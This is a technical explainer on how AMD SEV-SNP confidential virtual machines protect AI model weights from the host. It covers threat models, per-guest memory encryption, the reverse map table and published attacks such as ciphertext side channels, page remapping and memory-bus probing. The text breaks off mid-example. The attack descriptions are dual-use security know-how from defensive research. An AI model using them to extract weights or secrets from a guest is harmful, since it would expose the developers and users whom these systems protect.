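# Confidential virtual machines and the protection of AI model weights

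## What is a confidential virtual machine, and whom is it meant to keep out?

A confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, is a virtual machine whose memory and register state the processor protects from the server it runs on. AMD, Intel and Arm each have a design for one, and Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud all rent out machines that use AMD's. Confidential VMs suit anyone who has to work with secrets, such as health records, financial data or trained AI models, on a computer that somebody else controls. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, covers developers who want to run a model in another company's cloud or on a customer's premises without handing it over.

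The wider field is called confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as protecting data in use inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is isolated by hardware and can prove to outsiders what code it runs. A confidential VM is one kind of TEE. Disk encryption protects stored data and network encryption protects data in transit, but neither protects data in use, meaning data that a program has loaded into memory to work on.

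### Why an ordinary host can read its guests

A virtual machine is a computer made in software. One physical server can run many of them, each with its own operating system that runs as if it were the only one on the server. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines, schedules them on the processor and assigns them memory. The host is the physical server and the software that runs it, including the hypervisor. A guest is a virtual machine and everything running inside it.

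Sharing a server's memory between guests requires two address translations. When a program inside a guest requests data at a virtual address, the guest operating system's page tables map that address to a guest physical address. The guest operating system treats this as a real location in memory, but it has to be translated again. The hypervisor keeps a second set of tables, the nested page tables, which map each guest physical address to a location in the server's memory chips. Only the hypervisor needs to keep track of these real locations. Both sets of tables map memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, so the guest's page 1,000 might be stored in page 700,000 of the real memory.

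So the hypervisor can always locate a guest's data, and it also has the privilege to read it. AMD's *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains that on a conventional processor, code at a higher privilege level can access everything at the levels below it, and the hypervisor sits above every guest. This access extends to registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values currently in use. Whenever a guest stops running, even briefly while the host handles an interrupt, the host can read and change the guest's register contents.

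A host administrator needs no special skill to read a guest's memory. In a white paper promoting its memory encryption, AMD (2018) showed an administrator on the host locating a running guest's memory and searching it for credit card numbers. An ordinary hypervisor can also pause a guest and save a snapshot, a routine maintenance feature that copies everything the guest had in memory. Encrypting the guest's disk does not help, because the guest needs the disk key while it runs and keeps it in the same readable memory.

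Cloud companies guard against misuse by their own staff with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), points out that these controls are administrative and do not change the architecture. Someone who gets past them finds the data unencrypted.

### What there is to steal

The AI models behind chat assistants are stored as very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output, and they encode almost everything the model can do. In mid-2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights.

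To answer a prompt, the computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, mostly by multiplying matrices, in one layer of the model after another. Multiplying by an encrypted weight would not give a meaningful result, so the weights have to be in plaintext (unencrypted) somewhere in the machine while the model runs.

The one exception in principle is homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for calculating directly on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates it low on both speed and data size, and adds that homomorphic encryption alone cannot show that the computer carried out the right operations. A confidential VM still computes on plaintext, but is designed to keep it where the host cannot read it.

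A thief has to succeed only once, because a copied set of weights works exactly as well as the original and the owner cannot recall or disable it, as a company can disable a stolen password by resetting it. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a practitioner's essay, discusses models worth hundreds of millions in training compute, but a terabyte of weights crosses a ten-gigabit network link in under a quarter of an hour. The thief also doesn't have to copy the weights from the running model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the whole arrangement, and that a thief who takes only the encrypted weights can store them until the key leaks or the cipher fails.

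### A one-terabyte model on a customer's server

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the model takes up one terabyte. A customer wants to run it on their own server in their own building. The model would fill about 244 million pages of the server's main memory, and an ordinary hypervisor could read all of them.

Arrangements like this have three parties, on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's account:

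- The model owner, here the developer, wants to keep the weights from the other two.
- The data owner supplies the prompts and receives the answers. In the example these are the customer's employees, who may not want the developer or the server's administrators to read what they type.
- The operator runs the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this party the service provider, and in the example it is the customer's IT department or a contractor.

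With an ordinary virtual machine, the developer would have to rely on a contract. A confidential VM lets the developer deliver the weights encrypted, along with the software that will run in the guest. The customer's hypervisor starts the guest, which proves to the developer what it is, receives the key to the weights, and decrypts them inside memory that the hypervisor cannot read.

Vendors mainly designed the technology for public clouds, where the operator is a separate company with many other customers and a reputation to lose. The example is harder because the operator works for the customer, who would gain most from a free copy of the model.

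### Who is trusted and who is not

A threat model states which attackers a system should withstand and which components its designers trust. AMD's current design is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). In the white paper that introduced it, AMD (2020) treats the processor package, the secure processor and the guest itself as fully trusted. The secure processor is a small separate processor on the AMD chip that creates the guests' encryption keys and runs its own firmware.

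A user of SEV-SNP depends on fewer parties but much more heavily on AMD, which makes the chip. According to Asad and colleagues, the user must trust that AMD has not built a back door into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, writes secure-processor firmware without exploitable flaws, and issues certificates only for authentic parts.

The guest can be hard to trust because it may contain other people's code. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that cloud providers often insert their own components into the guest, such as the firmware that starts the virtual machine. The developer in the example would therefore want to choose or inspect every component.

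Everything else is untrusted. AMD's list includes the hypervisor, the host's BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), device drivers, cloud management software, other guests, and attached devices such as network cards and disks. AMD assumes all of these are malicious and may be working together. Asad and colleagues add to the list the host's operating system and the operator's employees, including those with full administrator rights on the host.

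A confidential virtual machine treats the host's software as hostile because an intruder could take it over, even if the host's owner is honest. A host also runs a great deal of software that an intruder could attack. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) notes that the Linux kernel alone had grown from under 200,000 lines of code to almost 22 million. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) likewise says the benefit is having less code that must be free of faults, whatever the host's owner intends.

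An untrusted hypervisor still controls when the guest runs, which physical pages hold its memory, and the devices through which it reaches the outside world. It also edits the nested page tables and delivers interrupts. Because it starts the guest, it could load altered software or leave the protection switched off. Attestation guards against this. The hardware signs a report that identifies the software the guest started with and the chip and firmware it runs on. A remote party, such as the developer, checks the report before giving the guest any secrets.

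### What the vendors leave out

The Consortium sets a modest goal for the field: to make reading a guest's data economically or logically unviable for whoever runs the platform. It states that some attackers, such as nation states, may weigh the economics differently. Within that goal, vendors exclude several kinds of attack.

Most plainly, a confidential virtual machine does not guarantee availability. The hypervisor can deny a guest memory or processor time, or never run it at all. AMD's design deliberately lets the hypervisor stop any guest, and the guest cannot prevent this. The customer in the example can therefore switch off the developer's model at any time. Doing so reveals none of the developer's secrets, but the developer cannot force anything in the guest to keep running.

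Many side channels are excluded too. A side channel gives away a secret through a by-product of a computation, such as its timing or power use. The Consortium's example is a program that multiplies by a secret number one binary digit at a time, doubling for each 0 and doubling then adding for each 1. The additions take time and power, so anyone who can measure the power draw closely can read the digits without seeing the memory. On a shared processor, a hypervisor can watch how a guest uses the caches, or the pattern of memory pages it accesses. AMD offers defences against some of these channels and leaves others to the people who write the guest's software. When researchers published a toolkit for measuring such leaks, AMD replied in its bulletin on *SNPeek* that the techniques were already known and out of scope.

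The user is responsible for bugs in the guest. If the developer's software has a flaw that a prompt can exploit, an attacker can get in through the software's normal interface, and memory encryption will not prevent it. Attestation does not help either, because it identifies the software without checking whether it is secure, so a guest with a back door still gets an accurate report of what it is running.

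The last exclusion covers physical attacks on a running machine. AMD distinguishes these from attacks on memory that someone has removed from the server. In a cold boot attack, a thief chills the memory modules so that they hold their contents for a while, then pulls them out and reads them elsewhere. Memory encryption defeats this because the modules hold only ciphertext. AMD does not claim to protect against tampering with the memory bus, which connects the processor to memory, while the guest runs. Its reason is that such an attack is complex and takes considerable access and resources. AMD maintained this position after researchers used a device on the bus to break the confidentiality of running guests, and announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. This is hard to reconcile with the position of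 the Consortium, which counts monitoring of the bus among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address.

The comparison of commercial designs in *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) lists denial of service against a guest and architectural side channels as out of scope for Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA, as well as for AMD's SEV.

### The operator's two roles

Because of these exclusions, the design treats the operator as hostile when it runs the hypervisor but trusts it with physical custody of the hardware. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the design relies on the operator not to attach probes to the memory bus or interfere with the chip's voltage. In current cloud deployments, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and keeps the hardware.

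ANSSI sorts attackers into other tenants on the same server, malicious administrators, physical attackers, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. A large cloud provider can separate administrative access from physical access, because the engineers who administer the hypervisor don't need to enter the data centre. The company also has strong commercial reasons not to attack its own customers. The customer in the example has both the administrator's password and the key to the server room, and may have a motive to attack. This customer could be a malicious administrator and a physical attacker at once, and SEV-SNP's threat model covers only the administrator.

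ANSSI advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the provider to find a provider they trust or to use their own hardware under physical guard. This is sensible advice for a data owner, but a developer who has agreed to put a model on a customer's server can do neither.

The developer might try to limit the damage by releasing the model only to servers in data centres it has reason to trust, but it cannot identify those servers through attestation alone. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) observe in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that attestation reports identify the hardware and the software but not who operates the machine. A genuine chip can produce a valid report whether it is in a locked cage or on a laboratory bench.

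AMD excludes some physical attacks from the protection it claims for SEV-SNP, a limit that popular descriptions often miss. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

### Four generations of AMD protection

AMD reached the current threat model in stages. Secure Memory Encryption (SME) encrypts memory under a single key for the whole system. This protects the data on a stolen memory module, but the processor decrypts the data for any software with access to it, including the hypervisor. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) gives each guest its own key, so a hypervisor reading the guest's memory gets ciphertext.

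SEV left a guest's registers unencrypted when the guest stopped. Kaplan (2017), in *Protecting VM Register State with SEV-ES*, described how a hypervisor could interrupt a guest during an encryption routine and read the key from the saved registers. In the running example, that could be the key to the model's weights. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) fixed this by encrypting the registers whenever the guest stops.

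A hypervisor could still tamper with memory it could not read, for instance by restoring an old copy of a page. AMD had designed SEV and SEV-ES for a hypervisor it called "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might have bugs but would not deliberately attack its guests. With SEV-SNP, AMD dropped that assumption and added protection against tampering.

The table follows the threat tables of AMD and Asad and colleagues.

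| Threat | SME | SEV | SEV-ES | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief reads memory modules taken from the server | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Hypervisor reads guest memory | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Hypervisor reads guest registers | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Hypervisor puts back an old copy of guest memory | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Hypervisor overwrites guest memory with junk | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
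| Hypervisor maps two guest pages to one real page | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Hypervisor switches the real page behind a guest page | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Attacker alters memory traffic while the guest runs | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Hypervisor refuses to run the guest | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Sources disagree about the first row. Bertani et al. list SEV as vulnerable to cold boot attacks, but AMD says every SEV generation blocks them. AMD's claim fits the mechanism better, because the keys stay inside the processor and a stolen memory module holds only ciphertext.

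The generation available also depends on the age of the server. According to *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021), support for SEV and SEV-ES arrived with AMD's first two generations of EPYC server processors, from 2017, and support for SEV-SNP arrived with the third, from 2021. The developer cannot use SEV-SNP if the customer's server is older than that.

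## How do per-guest keys hide memory from the host?

Under SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a guest's data with that guest's own key when writing it to the memory modules, and decrypts it when reading it back. This happens in the memory controllers, the parts of the processor chip that exchange data with the modules. Each contains a hardware engine for AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes.

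Data stays in plaintext inside the chip. The processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories near the cores that respond much faster than main memory. Asad and colleagues explain that encrypting every cache access would be unacceptably slow. In AMD's threat model, the whole processor package is also trusted, so encryption starts where data leaves the package.

### One write and one read

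Suppose the guest in the running example has just decrypted sixteen of the model's one-byte weights. The program writes them from a register to the guest's page 1,000, which the hypervisor has mapped to page 700,000 of physical memory.

1. The processor translates the address and attaches the guest's address-space identifier (ASID), a number that selects the guest's key. Say it is 15. As Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) describe in *Heracles*, a paper on attacking SEV-SNP, the ASID travels in the upper bits of the physical address.
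2. The sixteen weights go into the cache in plaintext, with the ASID as a tag. The tag stops the hypervisor and other guests from using this copy.
3. When the cache needs the space, it passes the weights to the memory controller, which looks up the key for ASID 15 and encrypts them.
4. The memory module stores 16 bytes of ciphertext.

The guest reads the weights back by requesting the same address. If they are still in the cache, the processor returns them immediately, without decryption. Otherwise the controller fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it with the key for ASID 15, and puts the plaintext in the cache, and the processor then loads it into a register.

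The hypervisor can also request page 700,000, but its requests carry ASID 0, which the chip reserves for the host. Depending on how the hypervisor makes the request, the controller either returns the ciphertext or decrypts it with the wrong key and returns junk. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the encryption engine has very little effect on overall performance.

### Who holds the key

The secure processor creates the key with a hardware random number generator when the guest starts, so two guests with identical software still get different keys. The key is 128 bits long on AMD's third-generation EPYC server chips and can be 256 bits from the fourth generation on. The secure processor stores the key in an encrypted record of the guest's state. To let the guest run, it also loads the key into one of the memory controller's limited number of key slots, over a hardware connection the hypervisor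 cannot use.

The ASID is a slot number that the hypervisor chooses and writes into a control block, which the processor reads each time the guest runs. The hypervisor can't learn the key from this number or attach the number to its own memory requests. It also can't start a second guest under ASID 15 to read the first one's memory, because the secure processor makes sure no two active guests share an ASID.

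A chip can hold the keys of only a limited number of encrypted guests at once. The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* explains that the processor reports this maximum, and that valid ASIDs run from 1 up to it. Asad and colleagues put the usual figure at a few hundred. If there are more guests than ASIDs, the guests have to take turns. The hypervisor has the secure processor remove one guest's key from its slot, flushes the caches, and then has another guest's key loaded. Without the flush, plaintext tagged with the old guest's ASID would still be in the cache when the new guest took over that ASID.

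This limit matters to a cloud company that runs many small guests on one machine. It is unlikely to affect the customer in the example, whose server runs one very large guest.

### Private and shared pages

A guest that encrypted all its memory could not communicate with anything outside. Its page tables therefore contain a bit for each page, which AMD calls the C-bit. If the bit is 1, the page is private and the controller uses the guest's key. If it is 0, the page is shared and the host can read and write it. The guest sets the bit, and the hypervisor cannot override it. The hardware always treats the guest's program code and page tables as private, regardless of the bit's value.

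Network cards and disks need shared pages because they read and write memory without going through the guest. Their requests carry no ASID, so the controller has no guest key to select. The usual solution is a shared area called a bounce buffer. To send data, the guest copies it from a private page into the buffer, and the device reads it from there. For incoming data, the device writes to the buffer and the guest copies the data into a private page. Linux does this automatically, but each transfer requires an extra copy.

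The host can read everything in the shared buffer, so the guest's software has to encrypt anything sensitive before putting it there. In the example, the model file arrives encrypted under the weight key, which is separate from the key that protects the guest's memory. The guest copies the file from the buffer into private pages and only then decrypts it. As the plaintext weights leave the cache, the memory controller encrypts them again under the memory key. If a programmer mistakenly had the guest decrypt the file inside the buffer, the customer could copy the weights without attacking the hardware.

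Newer AMD chips offer an alternative called Trusted I/O. A device that supports it proves its identity to the guest, which can then let the device access private pages directly.

### Registers when the guest stops

Before SEV-ES, the hypervisor saved and restored many of a guest's registers whenever the guest stopped. Kaplan describes how SEV-ES combined this into a single hardware operation that nothing can interrupt. The processor writes the guest's registers to a save area in memory, encrypts them under the guest's key, and loads the hypervisor's registers.

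The processor also computes a check value from the saved registers and keeps it in memory that no software on the cores can reach. If the check fails when the hypervisor tries to resume the guest, the processor does not run the guest. SEV-SNP also stops the hypervisor from writing to the save area.

But a hypervisor sometimes legitimately needs a register value. For example, a guest might run the CPUID instruction to find out which features the processor has. The guest puts its request in a register, and the hypervisor supplies the answer. When registers are encrypted, the hypervisor can't read the request, so the processor raises an exception inside the guest. The guest's handler copies only the value the hypervisor needs into a shared page and hands over control. The hypervisor writes its answer in the same page, and the handler checks the answer before using it. For CPUID, the handler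 can compare the answer with a page of expected values loaded when the guest started.

### The encryption formula

AES on its own always turns the same 16 bytes into the same ciphertext under a given key. If AMD had used it that way, the host could have seen which parts of the guest's memory held equal data. AMD therefore mixes in a value that depends on the address:

C = E_K(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here P is the 16-byte plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, and E_K is AES encryption under the guest's key K. T(a), called the tweak, is a 16-byte value that the controller derives from the physical address a. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying XOR twice with the same value cancels it out, so the controller can decrypt by working backwards:

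P = D_K(C ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where D_K is AES decryption. Cryptographers call this construction XEX, for XOR-encrypt-XOR. The 256-bit option uses XTS, a standardised mode built on it.

A toy version with blocks of four binary digits shows what the tweak does. Suppose the tweak is 0011 at address A and 1001 at address B, and the guest makes four writes in this order:

| Write | Address | Plaintext P | P ⊕ T(a) | After E_K | Ciphertext C |
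|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0101 | 0110 | 1010 | 1001 |
| 2 | B | 0101 | 1100 | 0100 | 1101 |
| 3 | A | 0100 | 0111 | 1101 | 1110 |
| 4 | A | 0101 | 0110 | 1010 | 1001 |

The guest wrote 0101 at both addresses, A and B, but the ciphertexts differ because each address has its own tweak. If the host copies ciphertext from A to B, the controller will decrypt it with B's tweak and get junk.

At address A, however, the ciphertext went from 1001 to 1110 and back to 1001. A host watching that address can be certain that the guest changed the value and then restored it, because each plaintext has exactly one ciphertext at a given address under a given key. The tweaks stay the same for as long as the guest exists.

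A cipher mode that used a new random input for each write would hide the repetition, but the controller would have to store the input for each block to decrypt it later, and the one-terabyte model alone fills 62.5 billion blocks. With XEX, the controller can encrypt or decrypt each block independently, without storing or fetching anything extra.

### What the repetition gives away

The leak matters because SEV-SNP, as AMD first shipped it, lets the hypervisor read guest ciphertext. Giner, Neela and Gruss, who developed the Cohere+Reload attack on SEV-SNP, give one practical reason to allow this, which is that a hypervisor may need to migrate a running guest to another server.

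*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described the first attack to use this, and called it a ciphertext side channel. The attack targets the save area because the processor writes the registers to the same physical address every time the guest stops. A malicious hypervisor can make the guest stop very often, for instance by removing the guest's access to a page. Each stop gives the attacker a new set of encrypted registers to compare with earlier ones.

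The attacker first builds a dictionary that pairs known register values with their ciphertexts, then waits until the guest runs a cryptographic routine and looks up the ciphertexts that appear. The project's web page, *What is CIPHERLEAKs?*, reports that the ciphertexts of the numbers 0 to 31 were enough to recover an RSA private key from the widely used OpenSSL library. For ECDSA, a digital signature scheme, the attacker needed only the ciphertexts of 0 and 1 to recover the secret random number used to create a signature, and could then calculate the signing key from it. Both attacks recovered the secrets with 100% accuracy.

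OpenSSL's programmers had already hardened these routines against other side channels by making them constant-time, meaning that neither their running time nor the memory addresses they used depended on the secret. This did not protect against an attacker who could recognise the values themselves.

AMD responded with a fix for the save area, available only on third-generation EPYC chips running SEV-SNP. According to Schlüter and colleagues, the processor now combines the register values with a new random value before each save, so identical register values no longer produce identical ciphertext.

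The rest of memory was still vulnerable. *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (Li, Wilke and colleagues) showed that any page can leak in the same way, including the stacks and heaps where programs keep their working data. Deng, Li and colleagues built a tool to search cryptographic libraries for this weakness and found more than 200 vulnerable places (*CipherH*, 2023). *CipherGuard* (2025) proposes a compiler that repairs such code automatically, partly by adding randomness to secrets before the program writes them to memory.

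These passive attacks required the attacker to wait for the guest to write a repeated value. Schlüter and colleagues found an active version. As part of normal memory management, a hypervisor can have the secure processor move a guest's page to another physical address, which re-encrypts the page with the new address's tweak. The attacker can therefore send the guest a guessed value, for instance in network traffic, and have the page containing it moved to a chosen address. The attacker records the ciphertext, then moves the page with the secret to the same address. If the two ciphertexts match, the guess was right.

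Guessing a random 16-byte block this way would take 2^127 attempts on average, which is impossible in practice. The researchers therefore looked for programs that write secrets one byte at a time. If the attacker knows the other fifteen bytes in a block, the remaining byte has only 256 possible values. They recovered passwords from the Linux programs sudo and bash, keys from the mbedTLS cryptographic library, and login cookies from a web server.

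AI models leak too, though the published evidence concerns prompts more than weights. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved many of a guest's pages to one address in turn and counted how often each ciphertext appeared there. The most common one was usually an encrypted block of zeros. Some language models set many intermediate values to zero, in a pattern that depends on the words they are processing, and the researchers used this to extract information about the prompt. They also cite earlier ciphertext attacks on neural network weights, but point out that those attacks were incomplete because they assumed the attacker could already separate the model's memory writes from everything else.

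The weights in the example are fairly hard to recover through this channel. The guest writes them once and then only reads them, so a passive attacker sees few changes. An active attacker would have to guess all sixteen weights in a block together. Cryptographic keys are easier targets, as most of these attacks show, and an attacker who recovered the weight key could decrypt the stored model file without reading any weights from memory.

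### Ciphertext hiding

AMD's more general defense is ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading guest ciphertext. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) dates the feature's addition to September 2023. Kalra (2025), an AMD engineer who wrote the Linux support for it, reports that when the feature is on, a host that reads a guest's private page gets the same fixed byte throughout. This defeats both the passive attacks and *Heracles*, because they depend on comparing ciphertexts.

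The option needs a fifth-generation AMD EPYC (Zen 5) chip. According to Yan and colleagues, the memory modules must also support an optional feature of the DDR5 standard. The server's operator has to turn the option on. Linux leaves it off by default, according to the patch description kept by syzbot, a kernel-testing service. The guest's owner can refuse to let the guest start without the option, and the attestation report shows whether it is active.

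Asad and colleagues say the hardware has closed this channel. That is true of a correctly configured new server, but for some time few users could get one. Schlüter and colleagues could not enable ciphertext hiding on their Zen 5 machines because they lacked some of the hardware, firmware or BIOS support it needs. When Yan and colleagues wrote, hypervisors at Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still read the ciphertext of SEV-SNP guests. The developer in the example should therefore insist on ciphertext hiding and check the attestation report before releasing the weight key.

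On older chips, the guest's owner has only partial defences. Fixing the guest's software helps against the passive attacks, but Schlüter and colleagues found that existing software defences do not stop theirs. In May 2025, AMD published a firmware feature that restricts page moves, which limits the active attack but makes it harder for the hypervisor to manage memory efficiently.

Ciphertext hiding only blocks reads that go through the processor. The memory modules still hold the same repeating ciphertext. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets* (2025) reports that researchers used a device on the memory bus to extract secrets even from systems with ciphertext hiding.

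### What encryption leaves open

Encryption keeps the host from reading a guest's memory, but the host still controls which physical page each guest address maps to. The hypervisor edits the nested page tables, so it could swap the physical pages behind two of the guest's addresses. Both pages would still decrypt correctly, because the data hasn't moved in physical memory and the address-based tweaks still match. The guest would then read valid data from the wrong page.

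The hypervisor could also save the ciphertext of page 700,000 and put it back an hour later. The old contents would decrypt correctly because the key and the address would be the same. If the page held a counter of how many prompts the customer had used, the counter would return to its value from an hour earlier.

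## How does the reverse map table stop the host from tampering?

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can tamper with encrypted memory in four ways without holding the guest's key:

- Remapping changes which physical page lies behind a guest address. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, describe a guest that keeps a login check on one page and a dummy function, which always returns 0, on another. The calling program treats 0 as success. If the hypervisor swaps the two pages, the program runs the dummy function instead of the check and lets everyone in.
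- Replay puts an old copy of the ciphertext back in the same physical page, as with the usage counter that returned to its value from an hour earlier.
- Aliasing maps two guest pages to one physical page. If the guest's pages 1,000 and 2,000 both lead to physical page 700,000, a prompt that the guest stores in page 2,000 overwrites the weights in page 1,000.
- Corruption overwrites ciphertext with arbitrary bytes, which then decrypt to junk. The attacker can't choose the junk but may not need to. If a program treats any non-zero byte as permission, a random byte grants it 255 times out of 256.

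According to AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP, such tampering harms a guest only indirectly, when the guest's software acts on the wrong data in ways that are hard to predict. AMD therefore set out to guarantee that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception. This guarantee does not cover shared pages.

The processor uses the reverse map table (RMP) to enforce three rules against tampering. Only a page's owner may write to it, which prevents replay and corruption. Each physical page can serve only one guest page at a time, which prevents aliasing. Each guest page can map to only one physical page, which prevents remapping. This last rule also depends on the guest's own software.

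### What the table records

The nested page tables map a guest page to a physical page, and the RMP maps in the other direction. It has an entry for each physical page that a guest might use, recording who owns the page and where in that guest's memory it belongs. AMD (2021) lists the entry's fields in its programmer's manual. The last column shows the entry for physical page 700,000 in the running example.

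| Field | Meaning | Page 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Whether the page belongs to a guest or the secure processor, and not to the hypervisor | Yes |
| ASID | Which guest owns the page | 15 |
| Guest physical address | Where the page belongs in the guest's memory | Page 1,000 |
| Validated | Whether the guest has accepted the page | Yes |
| Immutable | Whether the entry is locked against software on the main cores | No |
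| Page size | 4 KB or 2 MB | 4 KB |
| VMSA | Whether the page holds a guest's saved registers | No |
| Permissions | What each privilege level inside the guest may do with the page | Full for level 0 |

The VMSA field protects the registers that the processor saves when a guest stops. It marks the page that holds them, and the processor checks for this mark before resuming an SEV-SNP guest. The hypervisor can't set the mark, so it can't make the guest resume from a page of registers that it prepared itself.

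Software can't rely on how these fields are laid out in memory. Kalra (2023) warns in a comment in the Linux source file *AMD SVM-SEV Host Support* that the raw format is not part of AMD's fixed architecture. Newer chips have an instruction, RMPREAD, that returns the fields in a standard form.

### Which accesses the processor checks

The processor consults the RMP at the end of address translation, when it has worked out which physical page an access will reach. For an SEV-SNP guest reading or writing a private page, it makes these checks after the ordinary page-table checks:

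1. The RMP covers the page.
2. The ASID in the entry matches the running guest.
3. The guest address in the entry matches the address that the processor has just translated.
4. The entry is not locked.
5. The page size in the entry matches the nested page tables.
6. The guest has accepted the page.
7. The guest's current privilege level has permission for this kind of access.

Other accesses need fewer checks or none, as this summary of AMD's manual shows.

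| Source of the access | Access | RMP check |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Read any page | None |
| Hypervisor | Write to any page | The hypervisor must own the page |
| Guest without SEV-SNP | Read | None |
| Guest without SEV-SNP | Write | The hypervisor must own the page |
| SEV-SNP guest | Read or write a private page | All seven checks |
| SEV-SNP guest | Fetch program code or use its page tables | All seven checks |
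| SEV-SNP guest | Read a shared page | None |
| SEV-SNP guest | Write to a shared page | The hypervisor must own the page |

The processor checks the hypervisor's writes to guest pages but not its reads. AMD reasoned that encryption already keeps the data confidential. But the hypervisor could still read the ciphertext, which the attacks on repeating ciphertext later exploited.

A blocked write causes a page fault on the host. *SEV-SNP* (Kalra and Roth, 2022) presents Linux support in which the host's kernel kills an ordinary host program that tries to write to a guest's private page. If the kernel attempts the write itself, it crashes. The customer in the example could crash their own server this way, but the developer's weights would not change.

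In AMD's design, the processor prevents corruption by blocking the host's write, so no corrupted data reaches the guest. Asad and colleagues instead say that corrupted data would fail later checks in the guest's software.

They also say that a guest's accesses to shared pages bypass the RMP, but according to AMD's manual, the processor checks the writes. The RMP lists shared pages as belonging to the hypervisor, so legitimate writes pass. Without the check, a malicious hypervisor could map a victim's private page as a shared page in a second guest under its control, then use that guest to overwrite the victim's memory.

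Which check fails determines whether the processor notifies the guest or the hypervisor. If the guest has not accepted a page, the processor raises an exception inside the guest. If the owner or the address is wrong, the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. The guest receives no warning and can't complete the access until the hypervisor restores a correct mapping. Asad and colleagues say that tampering in general causes faults that the guest can catch, but this is true only of the acceptance check.

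### How a page changes hands

The hypervisor still manages the server's memory, so it needs some way to change the RMP. It can't write to the table directly, but it can use an instruction called RMPUPDATE, which changes an entry under restrictions built into the processor. Giving a page to a guest takes two steps:

1. The hypervisor runs RMPUPDATE on physical page 700,000, naming ASID 15 as the owner and page 1,000 as the guest address. The processor clears the validated mark.
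2. The guest runs another instruction, PVALIDATE, on its page 1,000. The processor checks that the entry matches this guest and this address, then sets the validated mark.

The hypervisor can't run PVALIDATE for the guest, and RMPUPDATE always clears the mark showing that the guest accepted a page. Otherwise the hypervisor could wait for the guest to accept a page, then change the address in the page's entry while the mark stayed set. The hypervisor can also revoke access to a page by using RMPUPDATE to take it back.

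The secure processor installs a guest's first pages because the guest has no code running yet that could accept them. The guest then accepts the rest of its memory, usually while it boots. The one-terabyte model would need about 244 million acceptances with 4 KB pages, but only about 477,000 with 2 MB pages. According to AMD's manual, a guest should try the larger size first and fall back to 4 KB pages if the hypervisor has supplied them. If the guest tries to accept 4 KB of a 2 MB page, the hypervisor can split the page with an instruction called PSMASH. The smaller pages stay marked as validated, which is safe because neither their owner nor their addresses change.

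AMD's white paper names eight states that a page can be in:

| State | What the page is for |
|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The host's own memory, ordinary guests, and shared pages |
| Guest-Invalid | A page assigned to a guest that has not yet accepted it |
| Guest-Valid | A guest's private memory, accepted and ready to use |
| Pre-Guest | Memory that the secure processor is preparing for a new guest |
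| Pre-Swap | A guest page on its way to disk |
| Firmware | Memory reserved for the secure processor |
| Metadata | Records used to check guest pages when they return from disk |
| Context | The secure processor's record of a particular guest |

The last five states are immutable. While a page is in one of them, no software on the main cores can write to the page or change its entry, and only the secure processor can move it to another state.

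Metadata pages extend the guarantee to guest pages that leave the server's memory. When the hypervisor needs to store a guest page on disk, the secure processor computes an authentication tag, a short value that reveals any change to the contents. It stores the tag and the page's guest address in a metadata page. When the guest page returns, the secure processor checks the contents against the tag and puts the page back at the same guest address.

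### A remapping attempt

Suppose the guest has stored weights in its page 1,000, which maps to physical page 700,000. An attacker who controls the hypervisor wants the guest to read something else from page 1,000.

The simplest way for the host to tamper is to edit only the nested page tables, so that the guest's page 1,000 maps to physical page 700,001. That physical page already belongs to the same guest, but its RMP entry lists its guest address as page 1,001. When the guest next reads page 1,000, the processor detects the mismatch and stops the guest before it reads anything.

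The attacker can do better by preparing an RMP entry first:

1. At the start, the entry for physical page 700,000 names ASID 15 and guest page 1,000, and it has the validated mark.
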